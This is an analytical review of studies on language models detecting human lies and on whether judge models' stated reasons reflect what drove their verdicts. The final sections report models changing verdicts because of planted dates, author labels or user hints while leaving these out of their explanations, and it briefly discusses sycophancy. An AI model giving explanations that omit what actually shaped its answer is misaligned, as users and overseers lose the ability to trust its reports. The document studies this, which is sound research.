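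o3: d′ = z(0.59) − z(0.25) = 0.23 + 0.67 = 0.90, and c = −½(0.23 − 0.67) = 0.22

Haiku: d′ = z(0.33) − z(0.08) = −0.44 + 1.41 = 0.97, and c = −½(−0.44 − 1.41) = 0.92

Haiku separated deceptive reviews from truthful ones at least as well as o3 did, but its threshold for answering "deceptive" was much higher. With a neutral threshold, o3 would have scored about 67% and Haiku about 69%.

These figures come from only 100 reviews of each kind, so they are imprecise. An approximate standard error for d′ is:

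SE² = H(1 − H) / [n φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n φ(z(F))²]

Here *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, *n* is the number of texts of each kind, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. For o3 under the neutral prompt, the standard error is 0.19, so the 95% range (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 0.54 to 1.27. The next table gives the results for all three prompts.

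| Prompt | Model | Accuracy | d′ (95% range) | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | o3 | 67.0% | 0.90 (0.54 to 1.27) | 0.22 |
| | Haiku | 62.5% | 0.97 (0.53 to 1.40) | 0.92 |
| Deception raised | o3 | 74.5% | 1.32 (0.94 to 1.69) | −0.02 |
| | Haiku | 58.5% | 0.47 (0.10 to 0.83) | 0.41 |
| Half deceptive | o3 | 67.0% | 0.90 (0.53 to 1.26) | 0.20 |
| | Haiku | 55.5% | 0.28 (−0.07 to 0.63) | 0.14 |

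When the prompt raised the possibility of deception, the models did differ in skill, with a gap in d′ of about 0.85 (95% range roughly 0.3 to 1.4). o3's d′ rose to 1.32 and Haiku's fell, though neither change is clearly larger than chance would produce. Under the third prompt, o3's d′ was back at 0.90, so the 1.32 may be partly luck. Haiku's d′ fell again under that prompt. Both alternative prompts led Haiku to label more reviews as invented, but this produced many more false alarms and caught few additional invented reviews.

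Haiku ranks as the best ordinary model only because the ranking uses accuracy. GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate on average, at 57% against 59%, because it called nearly every review truthful. Its average d′ over the three prompts was 1.06, about the same as o3's 1.04 and well above Haiku's 0.57. Barkett and colleagues call the comparison of o3 with GPT-4.1 under the second prompt their most definitive result. Under that prompt, o3 called 49.5% of the reviews truthful, GPT-4.1 called 93% truthful, and o3 was nearly 20 points more accurate. With a neutral threshold, GPT-4.1 would have scored about 67% instead of 55%, so most of the difference in accuracy came from its threshold. The remaining difference is within the margin of error.

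That estimate for GPT-4.1 is uncertain. Under the neutral prompt, the model labeled only one genuine review deceptive, and two more such errors would have lowered its d′ from 1.04 to 0.60. The estimate also relies heavily on the assumption that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, because it extends to a very different threshold. It would be safer to ask GPT-4.1 how likely each review is to be deceptive and measure how well its ratings separate deceptive reviews from genuine ones.

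o3's best d′ is only about half of what Laubrock's probes reached with much smaller models, so o3 left a lot of the information in these reviews unused.

### Whether reasoning made the difference

Barkett and colleagues suggest that the intermediate steps make a reasoning model "slow down" and evaluate a statement more analytically, which interrupts its tendency to presume honesty. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the models they compared differ in many ways besides reasoning. For example, Haiku is one of Anthropic's small, fast models, while Sonnet is larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can also answer with or without extended reasoning, and they do not report which mode they used.

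DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are the most closely matched pair, because the company trained both from the same base model. They are also the pair in which the reasoning model, R1, was more truth-biased, calling more reviews truthful than V3 did. If slowing down to reason interrupts a presumption of honesty, R1 should have called fewer reviews truthful.

The explanation fits the sensitivity results better. More careful analysis should help a judge tell deceptive reviews from truthful ones, whichever way its threshold moves. Averaged over the three prompts, sensitivity (d′) was 0.80 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.57 for Haiku, and 0.47 for R1 and 0.12 for V3, while o3 and GPT-4.1 were level. So R1 may have been better than V3 at telling the reviews apart, despite its stronger truth bias. The evidence is weak, because all three prompts used the same 200 reviews and the differences are not much larger than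 their margins of error. It also can't separate the effect of reasoning at the time of the verdict from the effect of the training that produced a reasoning model. Further training can change sensitivity in either direction. When Laubrock compared base models with their further-trained versions, Gemma 3 4B had lost sensitivity to deceptive reviews and Qwen3 8B had gained some.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation, not a cause, and that dividing models into two types is an oversimplification, but they still repeat the idea of slowing down in their conclusion. The study didn't examine the models' reasoning, so it provides no evidence that o3 reflected on the reviews in the way the explanation describes. A chain of thought might show a careful comparison of cues, or only that o3 treated "deceptive" as a more likely answer in a test of this kind.

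Isolating the effect of reasoning requires switching it on and off in one model. Velutharambath and colleagues did this through prompts, using the arguments in DEFABEL. A chain of thought made small models call more texts deceptive but left sensitivity near zero. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared thinking and non-thinking modes in judges that rate the quality of answers instead of honesty. The researchers changed things that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, and checked whether the judge stuck to its verdict. On one difficult set of conversations, the thinking mode was 5 to 12 percentage points more consistent, depending on what had changed. This suggests that reasoning can make a judge less sensitive to irrelevant features of a prompt. However, a judge of honesty could be just as consistent and still be wrong if it relied on a poor cue every time.

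*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compared sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want, in models with and without a chain of thought. It also tracked how the provisional answer inside three open models changed as they generated their reasoning. Sometimes this answer moved away from the user's view and towards an unbiased one, but the written reasoning rarely mentioned the correction. If deception judgments work the same way, reasoning could change a judge's threshold for calling a review deceptive without the written steps showing the change.

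### Truth bias and sycophancy

Barkett and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1, R1 and o4-mini recognized most genuine reviews but few invented ones, which they interpret as sycophancy, a preference for affirming a text over evaluating it critically. But any judge with a strong truth bias will show the same asymmetry, since it gets the truthful texts right by default. The prompts gave no hint that the user believed the reviews, so there was no opinion for the model to agree with. Under the second prompt, which mentioned deception, a sycophantic judge might even have leaned towards calling reviews deceptive, taking the mention as a sign of what the user expected.

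*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes truth bias, a readiness to believe, from sycophancy, which is agreement with preferences a user has stated. It also describes the gap that Barkett and colleagues found between reasoning and ordinary models as inconsistent. In its own tests of paired models from three laboratories, reasoning models gave in to user pressure about as much as ordinary ones did.

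An experimenter could separate sycophancy from truth bias by having the user call the review genuine in one version of the prompt and fake in another. A sycophantic judge would agree with the user both times, while a judge with only a truth bias would call most reviews truthful in both versions.

### One model with opposite biases

A model's threshold on hotel reviews may be a poor guide to its threshold on other material. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran twelve studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. They varied what the speakers talked about and for how long, whether the model received video or only sound, how many speakers were lying, and the persona, meaning the kind of person the model had to imitate. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, counts more than 19,000 AI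 participants in these studies. They were all the same model with different instructions, so they were not 19,000 independent judges.

When speakers talked about their feelings towards friends, Gemini called 71.7% of them truthful and was right 57.7% of the time, its best result. When speakers denied cheating, it called more than three quarters of them liars. Higley reports accuracy separately for lies and truths in one study with a lie bias, where Gemini recognized 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. These figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2 and a threshold (c) of about −1. In the studies about friends, the values are about 0.5 and +0.6 if half of the speakers were honest. Gemini's sensitivity was low in both cases, but its threshold shifted from favoring lie verdicts to favoring truth verdicts.

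When Markowitz and Levine used a realistic proportion of liars, Gemini's accuracy fell to 15.9% on a set of interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. A strong bias toward judging speakers as liars is enough to produce such a low score when most speakers are honest, so the score doesn't mean that Gemini read the signs of deception backwards.

The subject of a recording may therefore be one influence on the threshold, since a listener has less reason to suspect someone talking about a friend than someone denying an accusation. The language models given theories of lying as instructions showed a similar contrast between hotel reviews and cheating interviews. Markowitz and Levine's recordings differ too much from written reviews for a direct comparison with o3 or Haiku, but they are a reason to doubt that the ability Barkett and colleagues measured would carry over to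 other kinds of statement, as Barkett and colleagues expected.

### Later reasoning models

Few studies have tested newer reasoning models on this task. Loconte and colleagues published their review of the field in October 2026 but searched the literature in March 2025, before OpenAI released o3. The strongest reasoning models of late 2026 seem to have no published results on the hotel reviews.

The nearest evidence comes from GPT-5 mini, a small reasoning model that Qu and colleagues tested. Its sensitivity was close to o3's best result, but it had about the same truth bias as the older Haiku under the neutral prompt. The prompts were different, so the comparison is inexact. Still, GPT-5 mini is another case where training a model to reason did not remove its truth bias.

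*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found an even stronger bias in a different task, telling real product reviews from ones written by a language model. xAI's Grok-3 consistently classified the reviews as real. Across the models, accuracy was lower on longer fake reviews (r = −.47) and on those with longer sentences (r = −.61), though the reported significance levels imply that only about 25 fake reviews went into these correlations. The models may have taken length and elaboration as signs of a real customer, which a language model can easily imitate.

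Models may also have seen the Chicago reviews in training, since the positive reviews and their labels have been public since 2011 and the negative ones since 2013. Barkett and colleagues assume that the effect is negligible, but they did not test for it. The eight models' low scores make it unlikely that any of them recalled many labels. If a newer model scored 95%, however, the score alone would not show whether it had detected the invented reviews or remembered them, and researchers would need to collect new reviews to find out.

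## Statements about liked and disliked people: what a model's internal activity shows and what it answers when asked

Laubrock's probes separated invented hotel reviews from genuine ones far better than the models' own answers did, but the probes may have detected differences between paid writers and travelers. *Miami University Deception Detection Database* (Lloyd, Deska and colleagues, 2017) describes a collection that avoids this problem because every speaker in it both lies and tells the truth.

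### Four statements from each speaker

Lloyd and colleagues filmed 80 people (20 Black women, 20 Black men, 20 White women and 20 White men) talking about their social relationships. Each speaker made an honest and a false claim to like someone, and an honest and a false claim to dislike someone. For the false claims, speakers described a person they disliked as if they liked them, or the reverse. According to *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the speakers answered standard prompts in a laboratory for 45 seconds.

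The labels are correct only if the speakers followed their instructions. Loconte and colleagues classify such labels as clear but not verifiable, because nobody can check how a speaker really feels about a friend.

People who watched the videos judged 51.8% of the statements correctly, hardly better than guessing. On the same descriptions of acquaintances, GPT-4o scored 55.7% with examples in its prompt, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 67.9%.

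In August 2026, the blog Philosophy Bear published an experiment using the transcripts. The blogger trained probes on the activations of Ministral 3 8B, a small model from Mistral, and separately asked GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, which statements were true. This Ministral was a base model, trained only to predict how a text continues, with no further training to answer questions. One speaker's file contained the same statement twice, which left 318 usable statements, or 159 pairs, each with one honest and one false claim of the same kind.

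### From activations to a verdict

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every small piece of the text. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a separate, much simpler classifier that takes them as its input. The blogger's probes worked like this:

1. Ministral reads a transcript, with no question or instruction attached.
2. A program records the 4,096 numbers that the middle layer produces for each piece of text, then averages them over the transcript. Every statement is now a single list of 4,096 numbers.
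3. The program rescales the numbers so that each has the same average and spread across all statements.
4. A logistic regression learns a weight for each number from the labelled statements of seven-eighths of the speakers.
5. The regression uses those weights to estimate how likely each statement from the other speakers is to be deceptive.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the general formula, which for a yes-or-no label is:

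ŷ = g(w·h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The function *g* turns the total into a probability. Each statement can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The weights define a direction in that space, and statements further along it get a higher probability of deception.

The blogger held out each eighth of the speakers in turn, repeated the procedure with 21 random divisions of the speakers, and took the median result. Claims of liking and claims of disliking had separate probes, so each probe had to learn 4,096 weights from about 140 statements. With so few examples, a probe could fit its training statements perfectly even if their labels were random, so only its score on held-out speakers counts as evidence.

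The probes correctly classified 238 of those speakers' 318 statements, or 74.8%. They labeled 119 of the 159 lies and 40 of the 159 honest statements as lies, which gives a d′ of 1.34 and a neutral threshold.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a flexible enough probe can recover any property computable from the text (*Excess Separability*, 2026). The blogger therefore also trained a classifier on word frequencies, which got 67.3% of the statements right. The probe on the activations was more accurate, though much of the signal was already in the choice of words.

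The blogger describes the probes' accuracy of 74.8% as better than is typical for this kind of research, but Loconte and colleagues estimate an average of 74.4% across the classifiers they reviewed. The probes did better than RoBERTa, which scored 67.9% on these statements. However, they had an advantage because the blogger had already sorted the statements into claims of liking and claims of disliking.

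### Choosing between two statements

The blogger then gave the probes an easier task. From a pair of claims of the same kind by the same speaker, one honest and one false, the probe had to identify the lie. Psychologists call this a forced choice. The probes were correct on 139 of the 159 pairs, or 87.4%.

That does not mean they would be right about 87.4% of single statements. In a forced choice, the judge has two texts to compare and knows that exactly one of them is deceptive. Signal detection theory can put both tasks on the same scale. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, the judge picks the text with more evidence of deception and is right whenever that text is the deceptive one. The difference between the two amounts of evidence averages d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent amounts add up. It follows that:

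d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

For the probes, d′ is 1.41 × z(0.874) = 1.41 × 1.15 = 1.62. A judge with that d′ and a neutral threshold would be right on 79% of single statements. The last column of the table gives this percentage for every result. The d′ for word frequencies on single statements also assumes a neutral threshold.

| Judge | Task | Correct | d′ | Equivalent accuracy on single statements |
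|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Single statements | 74.8% | 1.34 | 75% |
| Word frequencies | Single statements | 67.3% | 0.90 | 67% |
| Probes | Pairs | 87.4% | 1.62 | 79% |
| Word frequencies | Pairs | 76.7% | 1.03 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pairs | 69.2% | 0.71 | 64% |

Most of the rise from 74.8% to 87.4% comes from switching from single statements to pairs. The probes' d′ of 1.34 on single statements corresponds to an expected accuracy of 83% on pairs. The other four or five points may come from comparing statements by the same speaker, which cancels out personal habits of speech, but they are also within the margin of error for 159 pairs.

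The blogger argues that the format is realistic because investigators can often find earlier statements by the same person that they know to be true or false. Such statements would help a judge account for how that person usually talks. But an investigator seldom knows that exactly one of two statements is a lie.

The probes chose correctly for 74 of 80 pairs from women and 65 of 79 from men, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .059). *Revisiting Perceiver and Target Gender Effects in Deception Detection* found that human judges also told truths from lies about relationships more easily when the speaker was a woman. If the difference is real, it may come from how the speakers talk, in which case any judge would be less reliable when judging men.

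### Detecting a feeling instead of a lie

A probe produces no reasons for its verdicts, and a reader can't interpret its 4,096 weights. The blogger learned something about what the probes relied on by testing them on a different kind of statement from the one they were trained on. Probes trained on claims of liking did significantly worse than chance on claims of disliking, and vice versa. If they had learned what lying looks like, training on one kind of claim should have helped them judge the other.

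One possible explanation is that the four kinds of statement seemed to lie roughly along a single line in the activations, from most positive to most negative: honest claims to like someone, false claims to like someone, false claims to dislike someone, and honest claims to dislike someone. When speakers lied, their statements sounded a little more like what they really felt. One probe could therefore treat less positive statements as deceptive, while the other needed the opposite rule. The table shows the results when each rule compares honest and false claims to like someone, or honest and false claims to dislike someone.

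| Statement | Tone | "Cooler means deceptive" | "Warmer means deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claim to like | Warmest | Right | Wrong |
| False claim to like | Fairly warm | Right | Wrong |
| False claim to dislike | Fairly cold | Wrong | Right |
| Honest claim to dislike | Coldest | Wrong | Right |
| True or false alibi | Probably the same | No better than chance | No better than chance |

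Both rules work in this database because the speaker's feeling and the kind of claim together determine whether the statement is a lie. Someone who claims to like a person but feels dislike is lying by definition. Whether an alibi is true has no such connection with warmth. Qu and colleagues found that invented hotel reviews overemphasize luxury, so a rule that takes warmth as a sign of honesty might classify the most enthusiastic inventions as honest.

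*Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes how a probe that seems to detect grammatical categories in a model may be detecting which words are present, because certain words usually belong to certain categories. Similarly, the probe here seems to predict the label "deceptive" from how the speaker feels.

Other research makes this interpretation plausible. *Actual and Perceived Cues to Deception* found that when people pretended to like someone they disliked, they described that person less positively and more neutrally than when they honestly described someone they liked. Language models also represent such differences in tone. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), a single direction in the activations captured most of the difference between positive and negative text. When the researchers removed that direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy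 at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, which shows that it had been using the direction for this task.

A single line from positive to negative may still be too simple. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) traced negative feeling to a model's early layers and positive feeling to its middle and late ones. The blogger used only the middle layer, chosen in advance, so an earlier layer might work better for claims of dislike.

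The speakers' choice of people could also explain this, without any leaked emotion. Speakers may have chosen a close friend as the person they liked and a colleague or former roommate as the person they disliked. If they kept those facts when they lied, a false claim of dislike would still describe someone who had known the speaker since school. A probe that detected close friends would then need opposite rules for claims of liking and claims of disliking, just as a probe for warmth does. Replacing every description of the relationship with "this person" and running the probes again would test this explanation.

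### The 94.3% result and a possible leak

The blogger's highest score came from a third version of the task, which also gave the judge the speaker's other two statements, correctly labeled. To judge a pair of claims of liking, for example, the method subtracted the activations for the speaker's honest claim of dislike from those for their false one, which gave a direction specific to that speaker. A second logistic regression combined the original probe's score with how far the two statements under test differed along this direction. It was correct on 149 of 158 pairs (94.3%), a d′ of 2.24, which is equivalent to 87% accuracy on single statements.

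The extra labels may have revealed the answers. Each speaker talked about one liked and one disliked person, so the speaker's honest claim to like someone and false claim to dislike someone are about the same person. If both statements mention a sister's friend called Dana, a judge could match them and work out the missing label without noticing any sign of lying or feeling.

The blogger acknowledged this problem and tested whether the activations could be used to match statements about the same person. Four statements can be divided into two pairs in three ways, so guessing would succeed for about 26 of the 79 speakers. The matching succeeded for 21, which seems reassuring, but the test may have favored a wrong division, the one that pairs the two claims of liking and the two claims of disliking. If the test matched statements by overall similarity, their tone would favor that division,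 and the score would be low even if the activations contained plenty of information about who was who.

The 94.3% method avoids that wrong division because it is given which statements are claims of liking. Its fitted weight for the speaker's own direction was negative, which means that statements about the same person tended to resemble each other when the kind of claim was held constant. Either a shared feeling or a shared name or workplace would produce this result. The word-frequency method also improved with the extra statements, from 76.7% to 85.4% on pairs, which fits either explanation. The blogger calls the 94.3% provisional and leaves open whether the check settles the matter.

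### Why an answer can miss what the activations contain

GPT-5.6 Sol judged 110 of the 159 pairs correctly, 29 fewer than the probes on a much smaller model. The blogger offers this as proof that a model's activations can contain an answer the model can't give. That is true in general, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

When a model gives a one-word answer, whether "deceptive" scores higher than "truthful" depends on a single direction in the final activations, which training has already fixed. A probe can use any direction at any layer, and it learns the one that best fits the labels. A base model's training favors tracking a speaker's mood, because mood helps predict the next word, but that training need not connect a lukewarm compliment with the word "deceptive".

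In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) distinguish this kind of failure from a simpler one, in which the information reaches the output but the threshold for answering "yes" is badly placed. They asked the very small Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. When valid conclusions were paired with invalid ones, a probe of the model's internal activity scored the valid one higher in 96% of pairs. The strength of the model's own preference for "yes" over "no" ranked 89% of pairs correctly, so most of the information had reached the output. Moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8B version, the probe ranked conclusions hardly better than the output did (98.9% against 98.0%).

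The strong truth bias of many judges in earlier experiments can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it looks like the same problem. A general leaning towards "truthful" applies equally to both statements in a pair and cancels out. GPT-5.6 Sol may have represented the relevant information about the speakers without using it to judge whether they were lying, or it may not have represented it at all. Nobody has published a probe of its activations on these statements, and the blogger did not report asking Ministral for verdicts, so the experiment compares one model's activations with another model's answers.

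The probes were also trained on labelled statements from the same database, while GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently given none. Such training helps a lot. The classifier that only counted words, without access to any model's activations, got 122 pairs right, 12 more than GPT-5.6 Sol. A fairer test would use one open model throughout, give it labelled examples before asking, and compare a probe with the model's own preference for one answer over the other.

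Some models may detect the feeling in a statement but misinterpret it. Miah and colleagues read their models' explanations for verdicts on these statements and found that the models often treated genuine admiration and affection as deception. According to the blogger's results, warmth in a claim of liking is a sign of honesty. To test whether a model can use this information in its answers, one could ask it which of two statements sounds warmer, without mentioning lies, and then apply the two rules from the table. If GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above 110 that way, its problem would be in how it gets from the feeling to a verdict.

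Even a good probe on the same model would not show what the model bases its answers on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that probing shows whether information is present, not whether the model depends on it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) adds that a probe can read a model's internal state and still fail to predict its behavior. To learn whether a feeling affects a verdict, researchers have to change the activations along the direction for that feeling and see whether the answer changes, as the study of sentiment did.

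### Academic work on activations and human lies

The blog post has one author and uses one database. Few academic studies have probed a language model's activations for signs of human lies. Laubrock's work on hotel reviews comes closest, and it has the advantage of comparing probes and answers within the same models. Most other studies have turned texts into numbers in simpler ways or fine-tuned a whole model.

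Loconte and colleagues report that researchers tested only 24% of the classifiers in their review on an independent dataset. In their analysis, accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average in such tests, and in some earlier studies a classifier that worked on deceptive opinions did no better than chance on deceptive plans. The Miami probes failed more severely within a single database, where their verdicts reversed when the statements changed from liking to disliking.

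Hartwig and Bond found that people, too, rarely mention the cues most strongly linked to their judgments. To see whether people can still use such cues, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, asked people and Llama 3.3 to rewrite accounts of personal events so that a classifier would change its verdict. The classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on real and imagined accounts, classified 78% of held-out texts correctly. People got it to label 52% of the honest accounts deceptive and 53% of the false accounts honest. For Llama, the figures were 4% and 91%.

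People and Llama both saw the classifier's confidence after each of up to ten attempts, so some people may have learned its cues from this feedback instead of knowing them beforehand. Llama still could not make honest accounts sound false. A much smaller model had learned to recognize those cues from labelled examples, but Llama did not produce them when asked. It may have lacked the knowledge, or its usual style of writing may make any account sound more honest.

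## Labels planted in the prompt that change a verdict and go unmentioned in the reasons

Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence of what a judge's verdicts depend on than a probe does. An experimenter gives the judge the same text twice, changing only a label that should make no difference, such as the year of writing. If the verdict changes, the label affected it, and the experimenter checks whether the judge's reasons mention the label.

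Researchers summarize the results with two rates. The verdict shift rate is the share of cases in which changing the label changes the verdict. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the label as a reason.

Suppose that a judge reads 100 hotel reviews, once with a note that the author wrote on a phone and once with a note that the author wrote on a computer. These are its invented verdicts:

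| | Computer note: deceptive | Computer note: truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone note: deceptive | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Phone note: truthful | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The verdict changed for 20 + 8 = 28 reviews, so the verdict shift rate is 28%. But the share of reviews called deceptive fell by only 12 points, from 50% to 38%, because the 8 changes in one direction offset 8 of the 20 in the other. Comparing only the totals gives this net shift, which can be much smaller than the share of verdicts that changed.

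Suppose that the explanations mention the device for 7 of the 28 reviews with changed verdicts and for 3 of the other 72. The acknowledgment rate is 10% across all reviews, but 25% where the device changed the verdict. The 25% is more informative, because an explanation need not mention a device that didn't affect the verdict. For the other 21 reviews with changed verdicts, the explanations left out something the verdict depended on.

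Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. If five out of 100 verdicts change when the experimenter reruns the test with the same note, the device may not have caused all 28 changes. Making the model always pick its most probable next word removes most of this variation.

### Judges of explanations and short stories

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models judged quality rather than honesty. They read two responses to the same question or prompt, chose the better one and gave a brief reason. One task used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations by Reddit users. The other used 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark.

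After the two responses, the researchers added a made-up sentence about each to the prompt. It either dated the response to 2025 or 1950, or attributed it to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. They then swapped the two labels and ran the judge again. The judge had to give its choice before its reason, so the reasons are post-hoc explanations.

The paper defines the verdict shift rate as the share of changed verdicts, but its figures are net shifts. On ELI5, for example, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when that answer had the newer date and 42 times when it had the older one. This is a net shift of 30 percentage points, but anywhere from 30 to 86 of the 100 verdicts could have changed. The table gives the net shift in percentage points towards the response with the label named first.

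| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New over old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Only GPT-4o received the expert label, and only on ELI5, where the label produced an 18-point shift compared with an unknown source. Neither model mentioned any of the labels in its explanations, citing instead qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

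With 100 pairs, a net shift of five points or fewer could be due to chance even if every changed verdict went the same way. The larger shifts are well supported, but the preference for a language model over an unknown source depends on four small results that agree.

Swapping the two stories' labels also misses some of the labels' effects. When the first story was labeled "unknown", Gemini chose the second story 21% of the time if it was labeled as written by a human and 47% of the time if it was labeled as written by a language model. Changing that one label therefore changed at least 26 verdicts, and the shift favored language models, whereas the paper's ranking puts human authors above them. Swapping the labels doesn't reveal this because Gemini favored the first story much more strongly when the labels were "human" and "unknown", in either order.

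A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six models, none of them recent, and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The next table shows net shifts on the LitBench stories, with acknowledgment rates in parentheses.

| Judge | New over old | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
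| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

Some of these effects are very large. Claude 3 Haiku's choice between two stories depended mostly on which one had the newer date, but the date never appeared among its stated reasons.

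Gender labels produced small net shifts, from about 6 points towards women to 4 points towards men, and no explanation mentioned gender. The shifts for ethnicity were also small and inconsistent. On the stories, GPT-4o had no net shift, while Llama 3 had a net shift of 8 points towards authors described as Black. Many verdicts could still have changed where the net shift was near zero, because a judge could favor women in some pairs and men in others.

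The word "never" in the paper's title is too strong for two of the models. On ELI5, the date appeared in 46% of Gemma's explanations and 57% of Qwen's, with net shifts of 37 and 32 points. Education appeared in 58% and 76%. For the other four models, the date never appeared in the ELI5 explanations, and education appeared in at most 7% of them. On the stories, the date appeared in none of Gemma's explanations and only 5% of Qwen's, though it still affected both models. A date may seem a more respectable reason for preferring a scientific explanation than for preferring a story. Mistral 7B's stated reasons in the DEFABEL study also changed with the subject of the text.

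An explanation that mentions a label isn't always faithful either. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations, although its net shift was only three points. The acknowledgment rate counts any explicit reference to the label, so Qwen may have called ethnicity irrelevant in some of these explanations. The rate is also a share of all explanations, like the 10% in the invented example, so it doesn't show how often a judge mentioned a label that had changed its verdict.

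Marioriyad and colleagues treat every label as irrelevant, which is debatable for ELI5. Experts are more likely to be right about their subject, and an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, so a sensible judge could consider who wrote an answer and when. Leaving the label out of the stated reasons is still a problem, because a user who reads only that the chosen answer is clearer can't find out that the decision depended on a date, or that the date was wrong.

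### From planted hints to the models of 2026

The test comes from earlier research on chains of thought. In 2023, Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman put misleading features into prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, and found that models followed them without mentioning them. A 2025 Anthropic study tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

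Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, the share of chains of thought that mentioned it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize a hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. But final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, and a keyword search also counts reasoning that brings up a hint only to reject it. Three grading methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

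Zhou, Sang and colleagues (*Did the Model Use That?*, 2026) tested eleven newer commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, though not the strongest of late 2026. They asked the models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, adding a user's suggested answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each model had to end its response with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or writing "none".

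The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of the reruns. They counted it as non-influential if the model rejected it, or gave the same answer in at least three of the reruns. They could then identify when the model's stated reasons left out a suggestion that mattered or named one that did not.

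Nine of the eleven models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it was influential. The table shows five of the eleven. Its last two columns are calculated from the published rates using signal detection theory, with influence as the signal. d′ measures how well a model's closing line separates influential suggestions from the rest.

| Model | Named when influential | Named when not influential | d′ | c |
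|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.17 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.80 | 1.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.77 | 1.67 |

GPT-5.5 named influential suggestions more than three times as often as GPT-6.1-sol, but its d′, which measures how well a model's acknowledgments separate influential suggestions from others, was about the same. The difference in rates came mainly from GPT-5.5's lower threshold for naming any suggestion. GPT-5 mini had the highest acknowledgment rate of the eleven models, but its acknowledgments hardly distinguished influential suggestions from others. An acknowledgment rate on its own is therefore as misleading as a lie-detection rate reported without the number of false accusations.

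Even a d′ of 0.8 probably overstates how well these models can report a suggestion's influence. In many of the non-influential cases, the model had given a different answer from the user's, so "none" was the obvious response. When Zhou and colleagues counted only answers that agreed with the suggestion, the models' balanced accuracy was between 50% and 66%.

What a model mentions also depends on where the information appears. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned 8% of the user suggestions that influenced it, but 92% of the influential answer keys in the system prompt, where developers give standing instructions. GPT-5 mentioned none of the eight answer keys that influenced it.

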